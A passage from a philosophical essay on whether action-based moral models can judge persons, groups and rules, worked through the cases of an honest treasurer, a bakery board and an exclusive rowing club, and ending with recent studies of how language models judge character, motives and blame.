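Each row gives the group's blameworthiness according to one member's beliefs, so members who disagree about the facts will get different totals for the same group. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose beliefs to use, and doubt that it is clear what a group's own beliefs would be. For the bakery, an obvious candidate is the set of judgments it formally accepted, namely that the test, the label and the supplier were all fine. Judged by those beliefs, the bakery had little reason to expect harm and so has a good excuse, but it has no such excuse if it is judged by what its directors knew between them.

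This method always divides the whole of the group's blame among individuals, but that doesn't refute Pettit, because the first condition simply assumes that such a division is possible. In 1968 the philosopher David Cooper compared group responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no single ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. Friedenberg and Halpern recognise that Cooper would probably reject their condition. Chockler and Halpern's degrees can't settle the matter either, because their total can't be compared with the group's wrong. Whether there is a gap depends on what the members could reasonably have done, and neither formula can show that unless its user specifies which options were reasonable.

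### What the formulas take as given

These measures are good at representing some of the facts that blame depends on: whether a person's choice mattered, how likely she thought it was to matter, what she would have had to give up to choose differently, and which outcomes she was trying to bring about. They also make it harder for her to avoid responsibility by pointing out that many others took part. An action-based model that returned only the verdict "wrong" on the committee's decision would provide none of this information.

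The formulas' results depend on how someone models the case. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers hadn't. Suzy's degree of responsibility for the same events is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model includes the possibility that Billy throws and misses.

Friedenberg and Halpern also simplify by letting each person act only once, but a board may sell bad bread for months while its directors learn from complaints. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) addresses blame for a series of decisions.

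The formulas also don't show who must pay. Under joint and several liability, a rule in American law, an injured person can recover the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers, who may then try to get some of the money back from the others. If the three directors were liable in this way, a customer could collect the full amount from the richest director, even if that director deserved no more blame than the other two.

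The formulas also do not include a test of whether someone is capable of moral judgment. They could assign a degree of responsibility to a faulty oven, and Chockler and Halpern apply theirs to parts of computer programs. Users have to restrict the formulas to moral agents and decide for themselves whether the bakery is one.

They must also decide which outcomes are bad. When the committee votes 11 to 0 to keep the sponsorship rule, each member's degree of responsibility for keeping it is 1/6, whether the rule is a disgrace or a sensible way of finding reliable rowers. The outsiders complain that the rule itself is unfair, and dividing responsibility among the people who voted for it cannot show whether it is.

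## When rules and institutions are unjust

Suppose Nadia moves to the rowing club's town. She rows well but knows nobody at the club, so she can't find the two members she needs to sponsor her. If she complained to the members one at a time, each would have a good answer. Those who sponsored their friends did them a kindness, and the secretary who returned her form was applying the rule as written. An action-based model would probably classify each of these acts as permissible, probably correctly.

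Yet nobody in Nadia's position can join. Suppose 200 people in the town want to join, 60 of them have at least two friends in the club, and ten places open each year. If the 60 are equally likely to be chosen, each has a one in six chance of getting in this year, and the other 140 have none. No single sponsorship explains their exclusion, because if two members had declined to sponsor one friend, the place would have gone to another of the 60. If something is unfair here, the fault seems to lie in the rule, or in how it combines with the members' habits.

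### A practice and the moves within it

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, separated the reasons for punishing a particular person from the reasons for having punishment at all, which people easily confuse. If a boy asks why a certain man went to jail yesterday, his father will answer that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, his father will talk about keeping everyone safe. A judge answers the first question by looking at what the man did, while a legislator answers the second by looking at what the practice will do for society.

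Rawls used this distinction to defend utilitarianism against the charge that it would approve of hanging an innocent man whenever that would deter enough crime. He replied that the critic must say who has the authority to order the hanging and describe the institution that gives them that authority. He invented one, "telishment", which lets senior officials convict an innocent man during a crime wave. It would be hard to restrain the officials, the public would not know whether a convict was guilty, and everyone would wonder who would be convicted next. The practice would very likely do more harm than good, even if a single hanging could conceivably do good.

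Rawls suggested that philosophers overlook the distinction because they picture all rules as summaries of past decisions. Someone who has several times thought it best not to tell a dying person the truth may make that a rule, and may drop it when a new case looks different. But the rules of a practice create the acts they govern. Running and sliding into a bag counts as stealing a base only in a game of baseball. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole hasn't understood the game. He can argue that baseball would be better with four strikes, but he would then be proposing a reform, which isn't part of a batter's role.

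The rowing club has rules of both kinds. The two-sponsor requirement defines a practice, since "sponsoring" an applicant would mean nothing without it, and the secretary can't waive it on the grounds that Nadia would be an asset. The members' habit of sponsoring friends is only a rule of thumb, so two members could watch Nadia row and sponsor her tomorrow. "I followed the rule" is therefore a good defence for the secretary but a poor one for a member who never looks beyond his friends, and it doesn't justify the rule itself.

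This leaves open what standard a practice has to meet. In 1955 Rawls used utility, which would let the club keep its rule if the members enjoyed their exclusiveness enough. He later rejected this reasoning in *A Theory of Justice*, where he held that advantages to many people cannot make up for sacrifices imposed on a few.

### Principles for institutions

In the same book Rawls insisted that principles for institutions and principles for individuals have different subjects and need separate treatment. His own subject was the basic structure of society, meaning the way its major institutions together distribute rights and advantages. He chose it because its effects are profound and present from the start. It gives some people better starting places than others before any of them has done anything to deserve one. His first statement of the principles for it was:

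- Each person has an equal right to the most extensive basic liberties compatible with similar liberties for everyone.
- Social and economic inequalities must be reasonably expected to benefit everyone, and must go with positions open to all.

The principle of liberty takes priority. Rawls later refined "benefit everyone" into the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they do the most for the worst-off. He does not require individuals to apply these principles to their own choices. As *Institutions and Social Justice* explains, he mostly requires them to comply with and support just institutions, and does not hold them responsible for reducing inequality themselves.

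Some of Rawls's smaller distinctions are more useful for the club. Formal justice is the impartial and consistent application of whatever rules exist. The club has it, because the secretary turns away every applicant without a sponsor, but Rawls observed that officials could run a slave society just as consistently. He also separated an institution's rules from the strategies people adopt under them. Sponsoring one's friends is a strategy, but anyone designing or reforming rules has to consider the behaviour they encourage. Finally, he thought that an institution is just or unjust according to how people actually run it, so reading the club's charter, which doesn't contain the word "friend", isn't enough to show that the club is just.

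A system can be unjust even when none of its institutions is unjust on its own, for example because one encourages hopes that another ignores. The town's schools might teach every child to row and promise them a future in the sport, while the only club admits only members' friends.

Rawls left private associations aside in *A Theory of Justice*, though he expected that a sound theory of the basic structure, suitably modified, would help with them. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), his principles limit associations from outside but do not govern their internal life. A church may expel heretics but may not burn them, and a university may not discriminate in ways that undermine fair opportunity. On this approach, the club may choose its members as it likes unless its choices threaten somebody's basic liberties or fair chance of an important position. Nadia's wish to row on Sundays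 involves neither. But if the town's solicitors found all their clients at the club, excluding a solicitor would threaten her fair chance to practise.

But a rule can stay within these limits and still be unfair. Rawls wrote that people with different conceptions of justice can agree that just institutions draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights, and that they strike a proper balance between competing claims. He had larger matters in mind, but we can also ask whether having two friends in the club is an arbitrary ground for admission. A sponsor can vouch that a newcomer will turn up on time and look after the boats. Friendship is a rough test of that, and a month's trial would probably be better.

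### Whether justice stops at the rules

According to Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)* (2009), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Where the Action Is" (1997), later reworked as a book chapter, that principles of justice apply to the choices the law leaves open as well as to rules. Cohen called his disagreement with those who apply the principles only to rules a dispute about the "site" of distributive justice. Macleod's *The Domain of Distributive Justice* (2012) explains "site" as the sorts of items to which the principles apply, so the dispute is about objects of evaluation.

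Suppose a surgeon could work for £100,000 but refuses to operate for less than £200,000. Paying her the higher salary helps the poorest patients, so the difference principle seems to allow it. Cohen's complaint is that the extra money is necessary only because she insists on it. If she really accepted the principle, she would not insist. A follower of Rawls can answer that the principle judges the basic structure and not her bargaining. Cohen replied with a dilemma:

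1. Rawls's reason for focusing on the basic structure is that it affects people's lives profoundly.
2. The basic structure contains either only institutions that the law enforces, or informal ones as well.
3. If it contains only legally enforced institutions, the focus is arbitrary, because informal ones also affect people's lives profoundly.
4. If it contains informal institutions as well, the principles must also apply to people's choices, because an informal institution consists of what people regularly choose to do.
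5. So there is no good reason to exempt the choices that the law leaves open.

Cohen's main example was the family, which Rawls himself had listed among the major institutions. No law determines who must do the housework, but custom may leave most of it to wives who also have jobs, and this shapes their lives as deeply as many laws do.

Step 4 is the most doubtful. A custom exists only because many people keep to it, but it doesn't follow that each of them acts unjustly, since the custom would survive if one couple shared the housework equally. But Cohen needs only the weaker claim that people who admit the custom is unjust can't also hold that their own part in it is beyond criticism. He accepted that they might deserve little blame for it, and that people may favour their own interests to a reasonable extent. In the club, that would let members sponsor some friends, but perhaps not use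 every sponsorship on a friend year after year.

Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, went further, arguing that the same fundamental principles govern both institutions and persons. He called this view monism and Rawls's view dualism. According to Murphy, people care about institutions because of what institutions do for people, such as relieving suffering or reducing inequality. Where institutions are bad and reform is unlikely, a person can sometimes do more for those aims directly. It would be odd if justice gave her a reason to campaign for better institutions but none to pursue their aims herself. For example, a rowing club member with a free Saturday might argue for a new rule at a meeting where he is sure to lose, or teach outsiders to row. On Murphy's view, the same aim supports both, and the member should do whichever helps more.

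Monism doesn't require persons and institutions to follow the same detailed rules. Murphy could accept that tax offices should redistribute income while most people get on with their lives, as long as this is only an efficient way to share out the work. Dualists think the division is more fundamental. Halliday (2013) credits a book by Kok-Chor Tan with renewing and extending the case for a version of Rawls's view. The view is attractive because it leaves people free to pursue their own projects if they live under just institutions and do their share to maintain them. Murphy's argument seems stronger where institutions are unjust, since dualists can't then say that somebody else is already doing the work. But even if the argument succeeds, judging a rule unjust doesn't settle whether a person has acted wrongly. The sponsorship rule could violate a principle that also applies to how a member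 spends Saturday, without the member violating it.

Andrew Williams replied to Cohen in "Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity" (1998). He started from Rawls's assumption that an institution's rules are public, meaning that everyone in it knows what the rules demand and knows that the others know it too. In Williams's sense, a rule is public only if people can know that it applies to them, what it requires of them, and how far others are complying. His answer to Cohen's dilemma is that the basic structure can include some informal rules and exclude others by this test. A norm against refusing to hire women might qualify, but a norm against demanding more pay than one needs would not, because nobody can tell whether a surgeon who does so is greedy or finds her work unusually exhausting. *Publicity and Egalitarian Justice* (2008) calls Williams's critique intriguing and lists among its subjects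 the amount of information that such principles demand.

Cohen answered that justice can require things nobody can check precisely. People in wartime Britain thought everyone should do their bit, although no one could say exactly how much that was for a neighbour with a bad back. Cohen seems right about justice, though Williams's condition still seems like good advice for anyone writing a rule. Nobody would know which members were complying if the club asked them to "sponsor outsiders whenever fair", whereas anyone could count the places if it set aside three a year for outsiders. But the exclusion would be just as unfair if nobody had thought of such a rule.

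### Sandy's search for a home

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young used the story of Sandy to explain how an injustice can arise even when nearly everyone acts acceptably. Sandy is a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. She has to move because a developer has bought her building to convert it into condominiums. Flats near her work cost too much, and the bus journey from cheaper areas is too long, so she puts her savings towards a car. She then finds a small flat some distance away, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which she no longer has. She and her children may become homeless.

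The people Sandy meets treat her decently, and the landlord asks for no more than other landlords do. Young concluded that Sandy still suffers a structural injustice, meaning that social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of deprivation or domination while giving others wide opportunities. The injustice lies in Sandy's position, which she would have been in even if a cousin had lent her the deposit.

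Young thought that blaming people is usually the wrong response to such injustices. She held that everyone who contributes to the processes through ordinary acts, such as renting, investing or voting on planning rules, shares a responsibility to work with others to change those processes. How much each person should do depends on things like their power and how much they benefit. This responsibility concerns what people should do from now on, and they can have it without being guilty of anything.

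Young still blamed people who commit identifiable wrongs, such as a landlord who illegally turns away tenants with children, so critics are partly wrong to worry that her theory lets wrongdoers off. Martha Nussbaum raised a better objection in her foreword to Young's book. If people have a responsibility to act and do nothing year after year, they must at some point be to blame, but a theory that only looks forward could not blame them for their past inaction.

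Young's account fits housing better than rowing, since missing out on a rowing club isn't the sort of deprivation she had in mind. It would fit the club if the same circle of friends also controlled the town's jobs and school places. Nussbaum's point applies either way. Members who had never noticed the exclusion may be blameless, but they can no longer claim ignorance if Nadia explains it at the annual meeting and they are still sponsoring only friends five years later. An action-based model could then classify their inaction as wrong, but only if somebody had first worked out that the exclusion was unfair.

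### The members' freedom and the outsiders' claim

The members can reply that a club is a group of people who choose each other's company, and that freedom of association would mean little if they had to accept whoever applied. This reply is stronger for a few friends who share a boat than for a large club with a charter, a committee and a boathouse, where most members hardly know one another.

American law makes a similar distinction. In *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984), the Supreme Court held that Minnesota could require the Jaycees, a civic organisation for young men, to admit women as full members. The Court gave special protection to small, selective relationships such as families, but found the Jaycees' local chapters large and mostly unselective. It also thought that admitting women would not prevent the organisation from expressing its views. Nadia would probably lose a case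 like this, since the club isn't excluding her because of her sex or race, but a legal right to exclude her doesn't make the rule fair.

It helps to compare the rule with others the club could adopt. Rawls assessed institutions by the prospects of representative people in each social position, and the club's applicants fall into two such positions.

| Rule for the ten yearly places | Chance for each of the 60 with friends in the club | Chance for each of the other 140 |
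| --- | --- | --- |
| Two sponsors for every place | 16.7% | 0% |
| Two sponsors for seven places, a draw among the 140 for three | 11.7% | 2.1% |
| A draw among all 200 for every place | 5% | 5% |

The members have a fair objection to a draw for every place, because it would give them no say in whom they row with. Their objection to giving up three places is much weaker, because they would still choose most newcomers and a trial month could protect the boats. If the club has the only usable stretch of river, the present rule seems unfair, because it denies 140 people any chance of rowing to give the members a small benefit. If an equally good club nearby accepts everyone, the rule seems cliquish but not unfair.

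### What a judge of the rule has to know

Suppose two towns each have a club like this one. In both clubs, the same number of members sponsor the same number of friends, and the secretaries return identical forms with identical notes. Anyone the first club rejects can join another across the river, but people the second club rejects have nowhere else to row. The complaint against the second club is therefore serious and the one against the first only slight, but a judge who had only a complete list of the members' acts could not tell the clubs apart.

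The missing facts are mostly about people who aren't members and things that didn't happen. A judge needs to know how many people want to row, where else they could row, and what membership brings besides rowing. She also needs to know the rule's purpose and whether another rule would serve it while excluding fewer people. Finally, she has to count the people who never applied because they had heard how the club works. Even the secretary's file of rejections would leave them out and so understate the exclusion.

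Somebody could put all these facts into an action-based model and ask whether the committee should keep the rule or change it. The answer will often, but not always, match the verdict on the rule. If half the members would resign over any change and the club would then close, the committee may be right to keep an unfair rule for another year. If the committee had promised the members a vote on a fair rule, it might be wrong to keep that rule without holding one. In the first case, Nadia still has a complaint about the rule, though perhaps not about the committee's decision.

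## Extending an action-based model to persons, clubs and businesses

Suppose a user enters the acts in the three cases into an action-based model that never misclassifies an act. The model classifies Ruth's act of handing in the money as right, with or without an audit. The rowing club fills ten places a year and each newcomer needs two sponsors, so the user enters twenty sponsorships, and the model classifies them all as permissible. It classifies the bakery directors' nine votes the same way, since every director voted honestly. Even if these verdicts are all correct, they don't settle whether Ruth is honest, whether Nadia has a fair complaint or whether the bakery did wrong.

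The results depend on which acts the user enters. If the user adds the directors' failure to ask each other whether to sell the loaf, the model might classify that failure as wrong. But a user who thinks to add it already suspects that the board did something wrong. The verdict would also apply to the three directors who kept quiet rather than to the bakery, which is what the customers asked about.

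A builder could extend the model in four ways:

| Extension | New input | Case it helps most | What it still misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn the question into a choice | The options of whoever has to decide, and the effects of a rule over time | Rowing club | A verdict on the person, group or rule itself |
| Add inferred traits | History, motives, what the person knew | Ruth | Which traits are good |
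| Treat a group as one more agent | Decision procedure, roles, what the group knew | Bakery | Which members are to blame, and harms that nobody decided on |
| Add new kinds of verdict | A standard for each kind | All three | A way to settle disputes about the standards |

### Turning the question into a choice

The members of Ruth's club have to decide whether she should count the cash alone. Suppose the box holds £100 each time, there are no more audits, and a second person's time is worth £25. Suppose also, using the same invented numbers as before, that an honest treasurer keeps unaudited money 5% of the time and an opportunist 70%. If Ruth has handed in money once without an audit, the probability that she is honest is 0.76, so the probability that she steals next time is 0.76 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.70, or about 0.21. The expected loss is £21, which is less than £25, so the members should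 let her count alone. If she has handed in money only under audit, the expected loss is £37, so they should pay for the second person. Applying a model to the members' choice can therefore distinguish two cases that are the same when it is applied only to Ruth's act.

Now suppose the box holds £1,000. Even if Ruth has handed in money three times without an audit, the expected loss is about £70, so the members should have a second person there. The larger sum changes what they should do without making Ruth any less honest, so they have used the model to assess a precaution rather than her character. Applying the model might also show that the bakery's customers should shop elsewhere, but that could be true even after an accident that wasn't the bakery's fault.

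Recasting works better for rules, because a committee does choose between them. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, give a general framework for such choices. They apply permissibility to policies and arrangements as well as actions, so an admission rule can be an option.

A theory can't always determine what is permissible by ranking all possible options once and permitting the best of those available. Dietrich and List show this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite dinner guest doesn't take the biggest piece of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece has gone, the medium piece is the biggest, so only the small one is permissible. No fixed ranking gives both results, because the medium and small pieces would have to tie in the first case, while the small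 one would have to rank above the medium one in the second.

Dietrich and List's solution has two parts:

- For each context *K*, the theory specifies a set *N*(*K*) of properties that matter there.
- A weighing relation ranks sets of properties against each other.

Let *N*(*x*, *K*) be the set of properties in *N*(*K*) that option *x* has in context *K*. Then *x* is permissible if *N*(*x*, *K*) ranks at least as high as *N*(*y*, *K*) for every available option *y*. In the cake example, the property that matters is being the biggest piece available. This property is relational because whether a piece has it depends on both the piece and what else is on the plate. Other properties, such as containing nuts, belong to an option in every context.

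The same method can handle the three admission rules that the rowing club might adopt. Suppose two properties matter:

- *M*: members choose most of the newcomers.
- *X*: some people have no chance of ever rowing.

The sets of properties, from best to worst, are *M* alone, neither, both, and *X* alone. *M* depends only on the rule, while *X* also depends on whether people can row elsewhere.

| Rule for the ten yearly places | If a club across the river takes everyone | If there is no other club |
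| --- | --- | --- |
| Two sponsors for every place | *M* | *M* and *X* |
| Two sponsors for seven places, a draw for three | *M* | *M* |
| A draw for every place | Neither | Neither |
| Permissible rules | The two with sponsors | Only the one with seven sponsored places |

If the committee had to choose between requiring sponsors for every place and drawing lots for every place, requiring sponsors would rank higher if there is another club, but lower if there isn't. As with the cake, no fixed ranking of the two rules could produce both results. The model also gives different verdicts on two clubs whose members have done exactly the same things, which a model based only on their acts could not do.

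The example is crude, because a rule that drew lots for one place a year would avoid *X* just as a rule that drew lots for three would, although each outsider's yearly chance would be only 0.7%. A builder could replace *X* with a series of properties of the form "an outsider's chance is *c*" and rank higher chances above lower ones. Dietrich and List represent utilitarianism in this way, with total welfare in place of *c*. The builder would still need to estimate the rule's effects over many years, including its effects on people who stop applying. The framework also accepts any ranking, so it could equally represent the members' view if they cared only about choosing their companions.

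A further problem is that permissibility here depends on the alternatives. Suppose again that the club would have to close if it changed its rule. If closing is worse than excluding outsiders, keeping the rule is permissible, and the result doesn't show that the rule is unfair. The builder could instead specify that a set containing *X* never ranks as high as anything, even itself. Dietrich and List describe a theory of this kind for violations of rights, on which sometimes no option is permissible. This would capture the unfairness, but it would also imply that the committee may not keep the club open. The model would have to apply two standards, one to the rule and one to the committee's choice, to show both that the rule is unfair and that the committee may keep it for now.

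### Adding Ruth's character and motives

An inferred trait can be another input, like the probability of 0.76 that the members used when deciding who should count the cash. It helps to predict what Ruth will do but doesn't explain why she does it.

Dietrich and List's framework also suggests a way to judge Ruth's motives. They point out that two theories can agree about every act but give different reasons. One theory might require Ruth to hand in the money because it belongs to the club, and another because clubs whose treasurers steal tend to collapse. If the two always permit the same acts, a perfect list of permissible acts won't show which theory is right. But the difference matters for Ruth's character, since the first theory suggests that a good treasurer respects other people's property and the second that she cares about the club's future. A model that recorded which properties matter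 under each theory could compare them with Ruth's own reason. Her reason would match the first theory if she handed in the money because it belongs to the club, but neither theory if she did so because the auditor is coming.

The philosopher Schwarz raises two difficulties about preferences in general in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. The first is how to decide which properties belong on the list. Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea because of the taste, but the coffee always comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. The colour of the cup then predicts her choices as well as the taste does. Similarly, if handing in money always produced a signed receipt, a model could use the receipt as the relevant property and still judge every act correctly. Schwarz suggests defining the listed properties as the person's reasons, but then the list can't also explain what a reason is.

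The second difficulty is that many good reasons wouldn't be on the list. If Ruth handed in the money early because the bank closed at four, her reason wouldn't match any property on the list, though there would be nothing wrong with it. The model would have to trace that reason back to something she ultimately cared about, such as keeping the members' money safe or impressing the auditor. To do that, it would need an account of her other beliefs and aims, which a record of deposits doesn't contain.

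Even a full account would not show which motives and traits are good. A person who always acts for the right reason in money matters might be cold or cowardly elsewhere, and whoever builds the model would have to decide how much those faults count.

### Treating the bakery as one more agent

To judge the bakery, a builder could enter it as the agent. Dietrich and List's framework allows this, because a context can include the agent's identity. They illustrate this with a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine of them if a passer-by called Jim kills the tenth. Under a theory in which an agent must never kill and should otherwise prefer fewer deaths, Jim must refuse the offer, although ten people will then die, and the captain must not kill the ten. The theory treats the same ten deaths differently because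 "the chooser kills someone" is true of that outcome when the captain chooses it and false when Jim does.

Suppose a theory gives weight to two properties of this sort, "the chooser misreports its beliefs" and "the chooser sells food that it has good reason to doubt", and ranks any option with neither above any option with either. When Director A votes on the test, a false "no" would misreport A's beliefs and an honest "yes" has neither property, so the theory permits the honest vote. The bakery can sell the loaf or hold it back, and the theory forbids the sale if the bakery has good reason to doubt the loaf. The theory can therefore consistently imply that the sale was wrong and that all three directors were honest.

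Whether the bakery has good reason to doubt the loaf depends, as before, on whether the model uses the premises that the board accepted or everything that the directors knew. So someone has to supply the board's procedure and decide what the board should have learned from its members. The model also needs information about people's roles, so that it doesn't assign blame to the bakery when an assistant secretly sells a rejected loaf. And it needs a test of which groups can act. Without one, a user could enter "the people who row on Sundays" as an agent, and the model would return verdicts on a group that has never decided anything.

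This extension helps less with the rowing club. If the committee votes to keep the sponsorship rule, the model can judge the club for that vote. But if the rule is a century old and nobody has ever proposed changing it, the club's only act is its failure to reconsider the rule. The model can't determine whether that failure matters until someone has worked out that the rule is unfair.

Researchers in machine ethics also study groups, but often to answer questions other than how to judge them morally. Pereira (2021), in *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality*, divides the field into an individual and a collective realm. The collective part of his work is about how cooperation can emerge in a population where some agents cooperate and others cheat. A simulation could show that the rowing club's members will keep cooperating with each other for decades, but not whether they treat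 outsiders fairly.

### Adding blame, admiration and injustice

Adding "blameworthy", "admirable" and "unjust" to a program's output is easy, but specifying when each word applies is hard. According to Pereira, a robot can't blame anyone unless it can answer much the same questions that Malle thinks people ask: what caused the event, whether the person acted intentionally and why, and whether they could have prevented the event. With these abilities and a measure such as Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, a model could establish most of the facts that blame depends on. It would still have to judge whether Director A's trust in the procedure was an adequate excuse.

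Each new kind of verdict needs its own standard. The standard for blame concerns excuses and the capacity for moral judgment. The standard for admiration concerns which motives and feelings deserve it, and the standard for injustice concerns which inequalities somebody has to justify. A builder might hope to avoid choosing standards by asking which attitudes are useful, and Pereira describes simulations that come close to this approach. Two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. An agent prone to guilt counts its own transgressions, and when the count passes a threshold, the agent punishes itself by reducing its own payoff and goes back to cooperating. Agents that always made amends did worse than agents that felt no guilt. Cooperation thrived when guilt-prone agents made amends only if a partner who had cheated showed guilt too.

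These simulations help explain why people might feel guilt, but they don't show when someone ought to feel it. If Ruth stole from a club full of unrepentant cheats, guilt might do her no good, but she would still have taken money that wasn't hers. This is McElwee's distinction between a useful attitude and a fitting one. A model needs to represent that distinction to use words such as "admirable" correctly.

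### Which extensions need a new standard

The action-based model can be written as *f*(*s*, *A*), where *s* is the situation and *A* is the set of acts. A user changes *A* to ask whether to trust Ruth or keep the rule, and changes *s* to include an estimate of Ruth's honesty or make the bakery the agent. Either way, *f* stays the same, and if it judged acts reliably before, it may still do so, provided the new information is correct. Getting that information may require another program, such as one that estimates honesty from a person's record, but the moral standard still applies to acts.

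New kinds of verdict require a different function, *g*(*s*, *x*), where *x* is a person, group or rule and the result is a judgment such as "dishonest" or "unjust". A builder could make *g* look like *f* by putting three treasurers into *A* and asking for the best. Dietrich and List's method of ranking sets of properties would work as well on treasurers as on cakes. But a ranking of treasurers by honesty would be what they call an axiological theory, a theory of how good or bad things are, which they distinguish from a theory of what is permissible. The format of an action-based model is therefore only a minor obstacle. The main task is choosing the properties and ranking that suit each new kind of object, and reliable verdicts on acts don't settle that choice.

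For many practical purposes, *f* with better inputs is enough. The club can decide who counts the cash without settling whether Ruth is admirable, and a regulator can decide whether to license the bakery without settling whether it is corrupt. But someone writing Ruth's reference or the bakery's history would need *g*.

### How language models judge persons

Language models will judge persons as well as acts, and researchers have started to test their judgments of persons. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten leading models which of two people was morally better. They first described each person by a single act from a set of 229. They converted the models' choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. They then described 160 people by two acts each and rated them in the same way. If a model judges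 a person by adding up their acts, the sum of the two single-act ratings should predict the person's rating.

The sum predicted people's scores fairly well. On average it explained 73% of the variation between the 160 people, ranging from 56% to 80% across the models. But extreme good deeds counted for more than the sum implied. People who had done one extremely good thing and one slightly bad thing scored 35 points higher than people who had done two slightly good things, although their sums were almost identical. All ten models showed this tendency. The effect was modest, since a 35-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of comparisons.

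Zhang and colleagues also gave ten of the comparisons to 25 human participants. When one person's deeds were clearly better, the participants agreed with the models 91% of the time. When one person had done an extreme good deed and a minor wrong, and the other had done two minor good deeds, the participants agreed with the models only 62% of the time, although the models were unanimous.

The researchers asked the models which person was better, never how wrong an act was, even when each person had done only one thing. The single-act ratings could therefore already reflect character. For example, a model might judge beating a cat to be less wrong than another act but a sign of worse character. The study shows that a model's rating of someone who did two things follows largely from its ratings of people who did one of them. It can't show whether those ratings follow from judgments of acts,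 so it doesn't establish that judgments of persons mostly reduce to judgments of acts. The study also described each act in only one way, so it didn't test whether a model rates someone differently for returning money when nobody is watching.

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had five models read about a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models rated the physician's character and four possible motives from 1 to 6, and Wu and Dreher compared these ratings with those of two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742. The table shows how much each average rating rose or fell when the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the group of 125.

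| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

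People and models both rated a physician's character higher when the physician reported the fraud, but the models rated the physician's motives more favourably than people did. People didn't think that reporting showed a greater wish to help others, and they suspected more hostility towards colleagues. Every model rated the wish to help higher, and three of the five rated hostility lower. In four of the models, hostility was also less closely related to the character rating than it was for people.

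People may be wrong about those motives, and may be too suspicious of whistleblowers. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the study shows that a model can match people's judgments of who is better without matching their reasons. A newer model with the same tendency might too readily infer that Ruth handed in the money out of honesty.

A test that asked only about the act could have missed this difference. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models whether a witness would be right to report a crime, varying the seriousness of the crime and how close the witness was to the culprit. Every model's typical rate of answering yes was above 90%, and closeness made little difference. When asked whether people actually report such crimes, the models answered yes much less often, and closeness mattered a great deal. They could represent loyalty's effect on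 what people do, but it hardly affected their verdicts on the act. The study did not ask the models to judge the character of someone who would report her brother.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found no significant difference between models and people in how responsible they held patients for their own harmful behaviour, but the models were reluctant to assign fault. They may have learned to be cautious about blaming patients, which could be a good policy for a medical chatbot even if some patients are at fault. Models aren't reluctant to blame in every setting. When models in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) divided blame between the author of a dilemma and the other party, most blamed the author more than human judges did. GPT-4o leaned only slightly towards blaming the author, with an average of 2.86 on a scale where 3 was neutral.

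A brief search of recent preprints turned up no comparable test in which language models judged companies or clubs, though a fuller search might find one. The experiments on people suggest how to design such a test. Researchers could give a model the story of the pesticide that affected people near a field, keep the number of victims the same, and see whether the model's verdict changes when the culprit is the company Stuza instead of Steve. They could also describe two clubs with identical members and rules, only one of which has a rival across the river.

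### Whether answering in words is enough

If a language model calls the sponsorship rule unfair, it has done something that Jeremy and MedEthEx could not, so it is already an extended model in format. It is extended in substance only if its answer depends on what makes rules unfair. Its answer might instead come from having learned that people usually complain about clubs that admit only friends.

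Looking inside a model doesn't yet settle this. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between words. In one prompt format, heads already found to respond to moral judgments responded just as strongly to phrases about a person whose conduct nobody was judging, and about a fifth less strongly to phrases about things. In another format, their response to the phrases about persons was roughly halfway between their responses to moral phrases and to phrases about things. Some of what looks like moral processing may therefore be a response to any mention of a person. Language models, rather than the study's human annotators, checked the 58 pairs of phrases about persons, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds, activity in those heads would be poor evidence that a model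 is judging Ruth's honesty rather than just reading about her.

Testing how answers change is more promising. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids the need for an agreed list of correct answers by checking whether a model keeps picking out the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter morally. For persons, groups and rules, a good test would also include changes that should matter:

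| Question | Change that should affect the answer | Change that should not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is Ruth honest? | She knew that an auditor was coming | Her name is Rita |
| Is the sponsorship rule unfair? | A club across the river takes everyone | The boats are green |
| Did the bakery do wrong? | A director asked whether to sell, and the others ignored her | A newspaper calls it a family business |

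A model that always gave the same answer would fail on the middle column, and one that changed its answer with every detail would fail on the last column. Someone has to decide which changes belong in which column, so the test still relies on a moral standard. But people who disagree about whether the rule is unfair may agree that the rival club is relevant.

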